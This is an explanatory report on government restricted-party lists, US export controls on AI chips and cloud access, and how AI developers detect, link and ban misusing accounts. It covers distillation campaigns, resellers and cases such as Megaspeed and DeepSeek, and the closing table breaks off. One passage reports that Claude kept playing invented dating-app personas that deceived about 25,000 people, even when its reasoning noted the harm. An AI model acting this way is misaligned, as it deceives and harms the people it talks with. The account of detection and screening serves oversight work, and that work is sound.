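# Restricted-party lists and user screening for advanced AI

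## What a restricted-party list is and where it applies to AI

A restricted-party list names people or organisations that a seller may not supply, or may supply only with permission. Governments have long kept such lists for arms, banking and goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has gradually tightened its rules on the chips that train and run the strongest AI models (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In 2026 the US government also applied export controls to some of the models. The companies that build the models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also decide whom they will not serve.

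A listing is a government's formal decision to put a party on a restricted-party list. It rests on statute and binds every seller within the law's reach, and a seller who ignores it risks fines or prosecution. A ban is a company's decision to close an account and refuse its holder further service. Because it rests on contract with that company, the banned user can still try a competitor. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, permits use under its consumer terms only in line with its policies, one of which sets out the countries and regions it supports.

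Either kind of decision needs screening, which means comparing customers with a list or a criterion before or during service. Screening by name produces false matches, in which the software flags a customer as a listed party when they are someone else. Some suppliers therefore add identity verification, which checks that customers are who they say they are, usually with a government document and a live photograph. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which governments first made for banks, require suppliers to identify their customers and assess their risk. A supplier can instead keep a list of approved users and refuse everyone else.

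### Names, classes and conduct

The simplest criterion is a name, because a seller needs to do little more than compare the customer's name and address with the list. But a company can register under a new name in an afternoon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can partly solve this by listing an address alone when several listed companies share it or when officials do not know who trades from it. The restriction then covers every company that uses the address.

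A second criterion is membership in a class, for which the seller has no list of members to consult. The class may be defined by place, nationality or ownership. Country Group D:5, a class based on place, is the BIS label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nationality was the criterion in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models. An ownership rule extends a restriction to companies in which restricted parties hold a set share, usually half. To apply any of these criteria, the seller needs information beyond the customer's name, from a company register, a passport or a network address.

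The third reason for restricting someone is past conduct. BIS's Denied Persons List covers people and companies that have lost their export privileges, typically for breaking export law, according to OpenSanctions' *US Trade Consolidated Screening List (CSL)*. AI companies likewise ban accounts for breaking their terms of use, for instance by distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one.

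In practice the criteria overlap. Officials put companies on the Entity List, described below, for what they have done or seem likely to do, but a seller who screens against the list sees only their names. Class membership can also serve as a proxy for unproven conduct. In September 2025, Anthropic closed its services to companies under majority ownership from places such as China. One of its reasons, The Decoder reported, was that such companies could use distillation to speed up their own AI development. The rule applies even to subsidiaries that have never tried distillation.

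### Where a supplier can refuse access

Most advanced AI depends on specialised chips, so the earliest point of control is their sale, when a manufacturer or distributor can decline an order. Once the chips are abroad, the seller cannot recall them, and the law can only put conditions on their use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, sets such conditions. (Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence".) National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator who switches installed chips to a restricted use now needs new permission, though this requirement can be enforced only if the change is discovered.

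A customer who cannot buy advanced chips can rent them by sending work over the network to someone else's data centre. Before November 2026 this was a wide gap in the American controls. The rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated, but the same companies could rent capacity on such chips in third countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. A provider can end a rental at once, but the customer keeps anything it has already made, including trained models.

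The third point is the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer can cut off a single customer, a country or everyone. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic disabled the two models worldwide because it could not tell foreign nationals from Americans. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight. Consumer apps work the same way and are as easy to switch off, but the supplier may know less about the user. A business signs a contract in a company's name, while a person who opens a chat account may leave only an email address, a phone number and a rough location.

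Downloadable weights are the exception to all this. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Once a developer has published the weights, it has no account to close, and a later listing doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The US government planned a control on the weights that developers keep private, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

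The effect of refusing a customer at the other points depends partly on what that customer can download instead. RUSI criticizes the debate about access for focusing almost entirely on closed models, and notes that Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models, is the most downloaded on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It also concedes that closed models are still better at the deepest reasoning about how to exploit software flaws. A ban from a closed model therefore still denies a would-be attacker some capability, though less than it would if no comparable model were free.

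### The main American lists

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that can receive US-controlled items only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in February 1997, according to its *What is the Entity List?*, and the early concern was the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The criteria are now much broader, and a party can be listed if officials reasonably believe it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee of several departments generally decides who is listed. Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications, and almost none of the usual licensing exemptions apply. A listing is not a complete ban, although The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that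 BIS is likely to refuse licence applications. The restriction covers goods, software and technology, not every dealing with the listed party.

The list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN list), kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), is much harsher. Americans must freeze any property of the people and companies on it and may have almost no dealings with them, which rules out selling them software subscriptions as well as chips.

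There are also smaller lists. BIS puts a company on its Unverified List when it has been unable to confirm that the company is what it claims to be. Exporters may still ship to the company, but they cannot use licence exceptions, and if the goods need no licence, they must first get a written statement from the customer, according to BIS's *Lists of Parties of Concern*. To spare exporters a dozen searches, the government merges the export screening lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury Departments into one file, the Consolidated Screening List, which OFAC's *Other Non-Treasury Sanctions and Trade Related Resources* describes.

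BIS can also restrict exports without a public list. In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without publishing a rule. BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about exports to China as recently as 2025, according to Mondaq (2026). Competitors and customers may have no way of knowing about the restriction.

The Pentagon's Section 1260H list, the one people most often misread, does not by itself prohibit sales to the companies on it. It is named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021 and identifies "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The law "simply requires publication" (DLA Piper, 2026), whereas an older provision, Section 1237, let the president use emergency economic powers against such companies. The June 2026 edition has 188 entities, by the count in Cross's *US Department of War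 Expands Section 1260H List* (2026), and now includes two of China's main AI developers, Alibaba and Baidu. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists both for an indirect affiliation with the state body that supervises government-owned companies and an affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba's entry does not oblige American companies to refuse it service, so a company that does so because of the entry is making a commercial choice.

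### Lists of suppliers

The Section 1260H list does restrict what the Pentagon can buy. Since 30 June 2026, Section 805 of the 2024 defence authorisation act has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or entities they control. From 30 June 2027, the ban also covers listed companies' goods and services bought indirectly through a contractor's supply chain. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) predicts that the first stage will have little immediate effect, given which companies are on the list, and notes that neither stage binds other federal agencies.

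Export lists such as the Entity List keep a capability away from a customer, while procurement lists protect the buyer from a supplier who might spy, sabotage or withhold supply. The System for Award Management, the U.S. government's general register of excluded contractors, belongs on the procurement side. So does the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which followed the company's attempt to limit how the military used its models. That designation concerns who may buy from Anthropic, but the rest of this subject is about whom the company may sell to.

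### One customer, step by step

Kallang Vision, an invented company, sells factory-inspection software from an office in Singapore. A parent company in Suzhou, in eastern China, owns 70 per cent of it. The parent is on only one restricted-party list, the Section 1260H list, and Kallang is on none.

Kallang first tries to buy a server full of advanced Nvidia chips. The distributor checks its name and address against the Consolidated Screening List and finds no match. The parent's name also returns no match, because the Consolidated Screening List does not draw on the Pentagon's list. Had the parent been on the Entity List, the distributor would have had to look more closely at the ownership, but the BIS rule that would extend an Entity List entry to majority-owned companies is suspended until 10 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10,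 2027*, 2026).

The sale still needs a licence, for two reasons unrelated to any list of names. BIS requires one for advanced chips going to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required one for shipments to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers chips especially likely to be diverted. A Singapore company with an American parent would be exempt from the second requirement if the exporter filed monthly reports, but Kallang does not qualify. Its application might still be approved, since BIS reviews licences under the Singapore requirement case by case.

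Kallang gives up on buying chips and tries to rent them in a data centre in Japan. Quantity now matters, because a supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips at full power, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Kallang wants fifty, far below the threshold. The operator will still ask who owns it, because BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of their data-centre customers' KYC checks and to treat missing answers as a warning sign. A cautious operator might turn Kallang away regardless, since linked data centres count together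 towards the threshold and one small tenant is hardly worth the paperwork.

Next Kallang applies for business access to Claude through the API. Anthropic's own rule bars it, although no government list does and the November rule does not mention chat models. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes as a problem companies from restricted regions that keep reaching its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and Kallang fits that description. The rule excludes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses from unsupported regions, and Kallang, at 70 per cent, is over that limit. If Kallang answers the ownership question honestly, Anthropic will reject its application.

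One of its engineers, a Singaporean, then opens a personal account in a consumer app from home. Nothing in an ordinary sign-up connects her with Suzhou. She may use the account for months before a work email address or a pattern of use reveals the connection and the provider bans her. Her colleague downloads a Qwen model in a few minutes without any check.

In the last refusal, Kallang is the seller. It offers its inspection software to a US military depot, but the Pentagon is barred from signing because a company on the Section 1260H list controls Kallang. The same listing had no effect when Kallang was the buyer.

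It can take a long time for a company to appear on a public list. Nvidia put the Singapore chip buyer Megaspeed on a private "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the Commerce and Justice Departments. BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms, including a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, to the Entity List about seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026. Until then, a supplier that checked only the Entity List would not have found any of them there.

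## How governments put a name on a list

In principle, the US government can add a company to the Entity List within weeks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department keep a list of foreign parties that it judges a threat to national security and foreign policy, and restrict exports to them. The department can add names without first publishing a proposal for comment, as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains. A foreign company may therefore learn of its listing on the same day as its suppliers. But BIS took about two years to list Megaspeed after opening an investigation, and it has not listed the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which a government committee reportedly approved for listing in 2025.

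### The test

Officials can list a foreign party for its past conduct, its present conduct or the risk it poses, but they first need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". The wording about facts resembles the standard that American courts apply to a police officer who stops someone in the street. It requires more than a hunch but far less than the proof needed for a conviction.

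BIS adopted this test in *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) because its other tools were unsuitable. Controls on a whole country or product affected too many innocent buyers, and a complete denial of export privileges could be too harsh. The Unverified List was too weak because it creates no licence requirement, so officials have no chance to examine a sale before it happens.

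The 2008 rule gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the armed forces of governments that sponsor terrorism;
- making, supplying or financing conventional weapons in ways contrary to US interests;
- obstructing an end-use check, in which officials visit a buyer to see where the goods went;
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of export violations.

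The last example matters most for AI chips, because it lets officials act before anyone has proved a violation. Some companies commenting on the draft asked BIS to limit it to imminent and serious violations. BIS refused, arguing that a violation's gravity depends on the facts of each case and that imminence was already the standard for temporary denial orders. The conduct need not involve American goods. But the rule excludes US persons, so BIS cannot use it to list an American cloud provider that rents chips to the wrong customer.

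### From proposal to publication

The End-User Review Committee decides on additions. Commerce chairs it, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy have permanent seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* allows any of these departments to propose a name by sending it to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee must vote within 30 days after the proposal is first circulated unless all members agree to wait.

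The committee can add a name by simple majority but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the president. A proposal also moves up a level if the members don't reach a majority by the deadline. A final decision counts as every department's consent to publication, and BIS then drafts the amendment. If the committee would rather notify one party privately, the chair prepares an is-informed letter instead.

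The 30 days start only when the chair circulates the proposal, and the chair has no deadline for doing so. The supplement also sets no deadline for BIS to publish a name the committee has approved. Commerce controls both steps, so it can hold up a listing even when the other departments outvote it.

Publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, is what binds sellers. Until then, the committee's approval creates no licence requirement for anyone.

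The committee also reviews names already on the list. In 2008 BIS planned to hold these reviews every year, but the current text calls only for "regular" ones. Members consider whether the original grounds still apply, whether the names and addresses are correct, and whether to add or remove affiliates. The reviews take a lot of work because the list is long, with more than 3,400 entries by September 2025, according to the data company Kharon. They are necessary because companies change their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry when the company renamed itself in 2022 and again in 2024 (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*).

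### What an entry contains

The rule that added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which BIS filed on 23 November 2026, shows what information exporters get about a listed company. Entries are grouped by country, with three companies under Malaysia, three under Singapore and one under Thailand. Each entry begins with the company's legal name and any aliases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), "7Road International" is an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai Megaspeed companies, so a search for "Megaspeed" alone could miss an order placed under that name. Addresses follow the names and help sellers distinguish a listed company from an unlisted one with a similar name.

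The country heading can be misleading. PT Megaspeed International appears under Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry counted only two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, as Malaysian. An exporter that screens only customers in the country named in the heading could overlook PT Megaspeed.

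The next column sets out the licence requirement. For all seven companies it covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. These items include American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that depend on them. Other entries can be narrower. The requirement applies when the listed company is the buyer, a middleman, the recipient or the end user, so an unlisted company also needs a licence to order on its behalf. BIS makes an exception for certain technology and software that companies share while drafting technical standards.

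Another column gives the policy for reviewing licence applications. Megaspeed's is a "presumption of denial". Under a case-by-case policy, officials instead judge each application on its merits. The rule also let shipments already on their way continue if they arrived within 30 days, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Some entries carry a numbered footnote that brings more foreign-made goods under the licence requirement. Megaspeed's entry lacks this footnote, which soon caused a dispute.

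The rule that adds companies to a list usually gives the reasons in a sentence or two for the whole group, and it does not include evidence that readers could check. When BIS listed the Chinese chip designer Sophgo and related companies in January 2025, for example, it cited their support for advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, their supplies to Chinese police, and a risk of diversion to Huawei, a Chinese technology company already on the list (Federal Register (2025)).

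### Listing by the Treasury, the Pentagon and China

The Treasury can add a name to its SDN list without a vote of several departments. The president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and issues an executive order describing whom the government may sanction. OFAC then assembles a file on each target, consults other departments and designates those that fit the description. OFAC can also act without warning the target, even though the SDN list has harsher effects.

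Congress requires the secretary of defence to publish the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies every year until the end of 2030, and to add or delete companies at least annually. In 2026 the deputy secretary made the decisions. To be listed, a company must operate in the United States and be active in commercial services, manufacturing or exporting, according to the Department of Defense's June notice. The timetable leaves less room for indefinite delay than the Entity List procedure does, although officials can still leave out a particular company.

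China's Ministry of Commerce runs two lists. Companies on the unreliable entity list may lose the right to trade with China or invest there. China added 11 American companies to this list on 4 April 2025, barring them from China-related imports and exports and from new investments in the country. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the ministry later suspended the measures and that Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with the 11.

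The Chinese export control list resembles the Entity List more closely. It restricts supplying named foreign companies with goods that have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the ministry added ten American defence, aerospace, materials and technology companies to the list. Exporters must stop affected sales unless they obtain a licence, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*.

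### DeepSeek: approved but not listed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for strong AI models that anyone can download, is not on the Entity List. In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the committee had approved adding it in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration had then held the listings back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to the report (summarised in Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The government has not published the vote or the reasons for it. A senior State Department official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

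Listing an AI developer would have had a precedent. In one of two rules issued on 15 January 2025, BIS listed Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models. The law firm Thompson Hine counted 27 additions across the two rules, including the Sophgo group.

The timing fits the diplomatic explanation. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, its ownership rule for the Entity List. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered about 20,000 more companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October, Commerce suspended the rule and paused export control actions affecting China. Koren and Spicher found that BIS had added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. By 26 June 2026 it had gone eight months without adding any, the longest gap since 2008.

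The truce may not account for all of the slowdown. According to Kharon, BIS added nobody between March and September 2025, before the Busan summit. It then listed 32 parties even while trade talks with China were under way, but new listings stopped altogether after the summit.

By November 2026 both governments were using suspensions of security measures as concessions in trade talks. On 9 November Beijing extended its suspension of the unreliable entity list measures by two months, and BIS did the same for its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Xinhua described the Chinese extension as part of what the two sides had agreed in the talks.

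Leaving DeepSeek off the Entity List has less practical effect than headlines suggest, because exporters already need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. A listing would extend the licence requirement to ordinary American software, servers and components, which DeepSeek can often buy without one. Americans could still use DeepSeek's models, since the list restricts only what goes to a company.

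The pause does more damage to the list as a source of information. BIS set out in 2008 to tell the public more about risky buyers. If officials have judged more than 100 companies a risk but publish none of their names, an exporter who finds no match can no longer assume that the government has no objection. Koren and Spicher argue that smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies that matter. The administration can argue that the truce was worth more than the listings, but outsiders cannot judge that claim while the committee's evidence remains secret.

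### Megaspeed: listed after two years

Megaspeed rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited by NextShark. Such rentals were legal in themselves at the time, but investigators wanted to know whether Megaspeed had also diverted chips, meaning sent them to buyers or for uses that the licence rules forbid.

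The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described part of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, while BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

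Commerce listed Megaspeed only in the middle of a scandal. In November 2026 news broke of an affair between Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing calls groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained publicly that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days.

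Bessent's complaint is hard to reconcile with the voting rules. The Trade Representative's office has no seat on the committee, but State, Defense and the Treasury would have held three of the five votes if the Treasury was taking part. They could have proposed the listing themselves and outvoted Commerce. No public record shows whether any of them proposed it, or whether Commerce failed to circulate a proposal or to act on an approved one.

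The pause in actions affecting China may also have delayed action on Megaspeed, and media reports accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling. The delay may also have a less political explanation. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Prosecutors can have good reasons to avoid a public step while they gather evidence. The joint statement gives no reason for the delay, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

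When BIS did act, it claimed only a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not allege that any diversion had taken place, and it did not name the chips or the buyers. A significant risk is enough under the 2008 test, so BIS did not have to prove in public what prosecutors had not yet charged.

The same sentence covered Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that buys computing capacity in the region for Alibaba. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Reuters all the companies had some link to Megaspeed. The rule does not explain Apex's link or name its parent. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue legal remedies, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including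 Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. From the one-sentence explanation, an outsider cannot tell whether officials had evidence against Apex itself or only against its business partner.

The seven were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. BIS listed none of them under China. It has listed no Chinese AI developer since the report about DeepSeek, and Apex is the closest it has come to doing so.

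### The missing footnote

The rule drew criticism within a day because none of the seven entries carried Footnote 4. The footnote matters because American companies design most advanced AI chips but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. US law covers certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment, under provisions called foreign direct product rules. One of these rules applies only when a company with Footnote 4 beside its name is involved in the sale.

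Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that without the footnote the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia processors. He noted that Commerce had attached the footnote to Chinese companies listed over similar concerns. BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman disagreed, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, and another Commerce official added that existing rules already covered all AI chips shipped abroad, according to Gulf News' *Commerce Department adds Singapore firm and six others to entity list*.

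BIS has the stronger argument on the most powerful chips. A separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies worldwide based on the chip, whatever the customer's footnote. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it amended its rules on 19 November. Because those chips are already subject to the EAR, Megaspeed's entry covers them.

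The listing also makes licences harder to get for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November rule already required a licence for these but left Megaspeed a chance of approval, whereas officials will now start from refusal. McGuire's criticism still holds for some weaker foreign-made processors, networking chips and other data-centre equipment that fall outside the EAR without the footnote. Commerce has not said whether it left the footnote out by mistake or on purpose.

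### Nvidia's earlier refusal

Nvidia's no-sell list was faster than the government's procedure but much narrower. Nvidia did not have to publish its reasons or wait for a committee, and the joint statement does not explain why Nvidia acted. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a customer can lose its supplier this way without official notice or a match on any public list.

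Other sellers might not have known of Nvidia's decision. McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and he has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered the subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The joint statement addresses neither point. BIS's listing names both subsidiaries and binds every exporter of goods subject to the EAR.

The rule also prompted action by Malaysia, whose government is not bound by American export law. The day after BIS filed the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that it would advise data-centre operators in the country not to provide infrastructure, space or services to any of the seven companies. If the operators follow this advice, Megaspeed could have trouble running equipment it already owns there. Neither Nvidia's refusal nor the American licence requirement on new purchases would have had that effect.

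## How AI companies decide whom to ban

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). On an average day, it banned more accounts than the Entity List has entries. Like Nvidia with its no-sell list, Anthropic can make these decisions without any public procedure.

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition). The company does not break these figures down by reason, so the eightfold rise in the following six months could come from more customers, better detection or resellers who register thousands of accounts.

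Users banned by Anthropic filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 of them, about one in ten. In the second half of 2024 they won 1,500 out of 36,000, or about one in 24, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). These rates don't measure how often the company bans people by mistake, because someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and some customers who were wrongly banned will not bother.

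OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts networks of accounts in its threat reports. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). Its reports from June and July 2026 describe what the banned accounts did but do not give the number of accounts.

### What draws attention to an account

Anthropic's help pages give three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Location alone is enough, so a student in Shanghai risks a ban if Anthropic finds out where she is, even if she uses Claude only to correct her English.

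Anthropic identifies possible violations through its own automated detection and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Much of the detection relies on classifiers, programs that sort requests by how closely they resemble prohibited ones. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed research would have made the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the classifier had stopped every related exchange, but staff investigated further because the work was planned for a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions Anthropic does not serve.

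Other misuse looks harmless when each message is read alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of ordinary customers might send something similar. The company became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

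A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps posed a similar problem. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people who thought they were meeting humans. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception, so investigators had to look at the whole operation to recognize it. Claude kept playing its part even in the few sampled cases where its reasoning had noted the harm.

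Tips from other companies also start investigations. OpenAI began looking into a scam network around Poipet, a Cambodian border city, after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The network used ChatGPT to translate messages to its victims and to create images of forged passports and legal notices.

### Linking accounts to each other

Once one account looks suspicious, investigators search for others run by the same people. Anthropic linked the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. In another case, it traced an account's logins to intermediary servers that an already banned group of accounts had also used.

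Such links can mislead, because many of these accounts belong to resellers, who buy access to a model and sell it on to people the developer would refuse. Two accounts that share a network address may have only a reseller in common. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from its competitors DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another account, used to draft a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

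### Attributing a network to an actor

A company can ban a network of accounts without knowing who runs it, but Anthropic tries to identify the operator so that it can act against all of an organisation's accounts at once. It relies heavily on request metadata, the information that accompanies a request other than its text. Anthropic says it used metadata to identify specific DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata from other accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models.

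For MiniMax, another Chinese developer, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick switch is weak evidence of who was responsible, since any heavy user might switch to a better model on the day it comes out.

Anthropic gives each actor a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". DeepSeek is GTG-16001. These numbers are the closest thing the company has to entries on a restricted-party list, but another seller could not screen customers with the numbers alone. In the dating-app case, Anthropic also published web domains and a network address that the studio controlled, which other companies can check against their own records.

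OpenAI more often describes the people behind an account without naming their organisation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that it banned. One group wrote posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices. OpenAI concluded from its members' Chinese prompts and the work reports they uploaded that they probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other group used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". Some of OpenAI's attributions can also draw on public evidence. In its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators found online activity consistent with tactics a user had described to ChatGPT.

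These decisions depend on access to what customers write. BIS usually has to infer a buyer's intentions from shipping records and inspections, while an AI company may have the buyer's own plans on its servers. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not keep their conversations, so it lacks this evidence about them. Anthropic now argues that safe access to its strongest biological capabilities requires at least some data retention.

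### The ban and the records behind it

When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. If it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, its systems can require identity verification and ban anyone who fails.

The formal reason for a ban can differ from the reason for the investigation. In two cases from 2026, researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could have led to medicines or harmful agents. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, since it targets known biological weapons and cannot reliably determine a scientist's intent. The company banned the accounts for breaking its regional restrictions, which is much easier to prove than harmful intent. The regional rule also catches much harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial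 state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A company needs some record of a banned actor to recognise them if they return. Anthropic mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", which identifies actors by how they use the model instead of by name. OpenAI says only that it took steps to make it harder for the Cambodian network to return. Neither company explains in these reports how long it keeps such records, or how closely a new customer must resemble a banned one before the company acts.

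The companies have a good reason for this secrecy, because banned users could use a published threshold to work out what to change. But it also prevents outsiders from estimating how many new customers the companies reject because of false matches.

### The distillation accusations in numbers

In its first large disclosure, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter seen by Reuters of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

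In September Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
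| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
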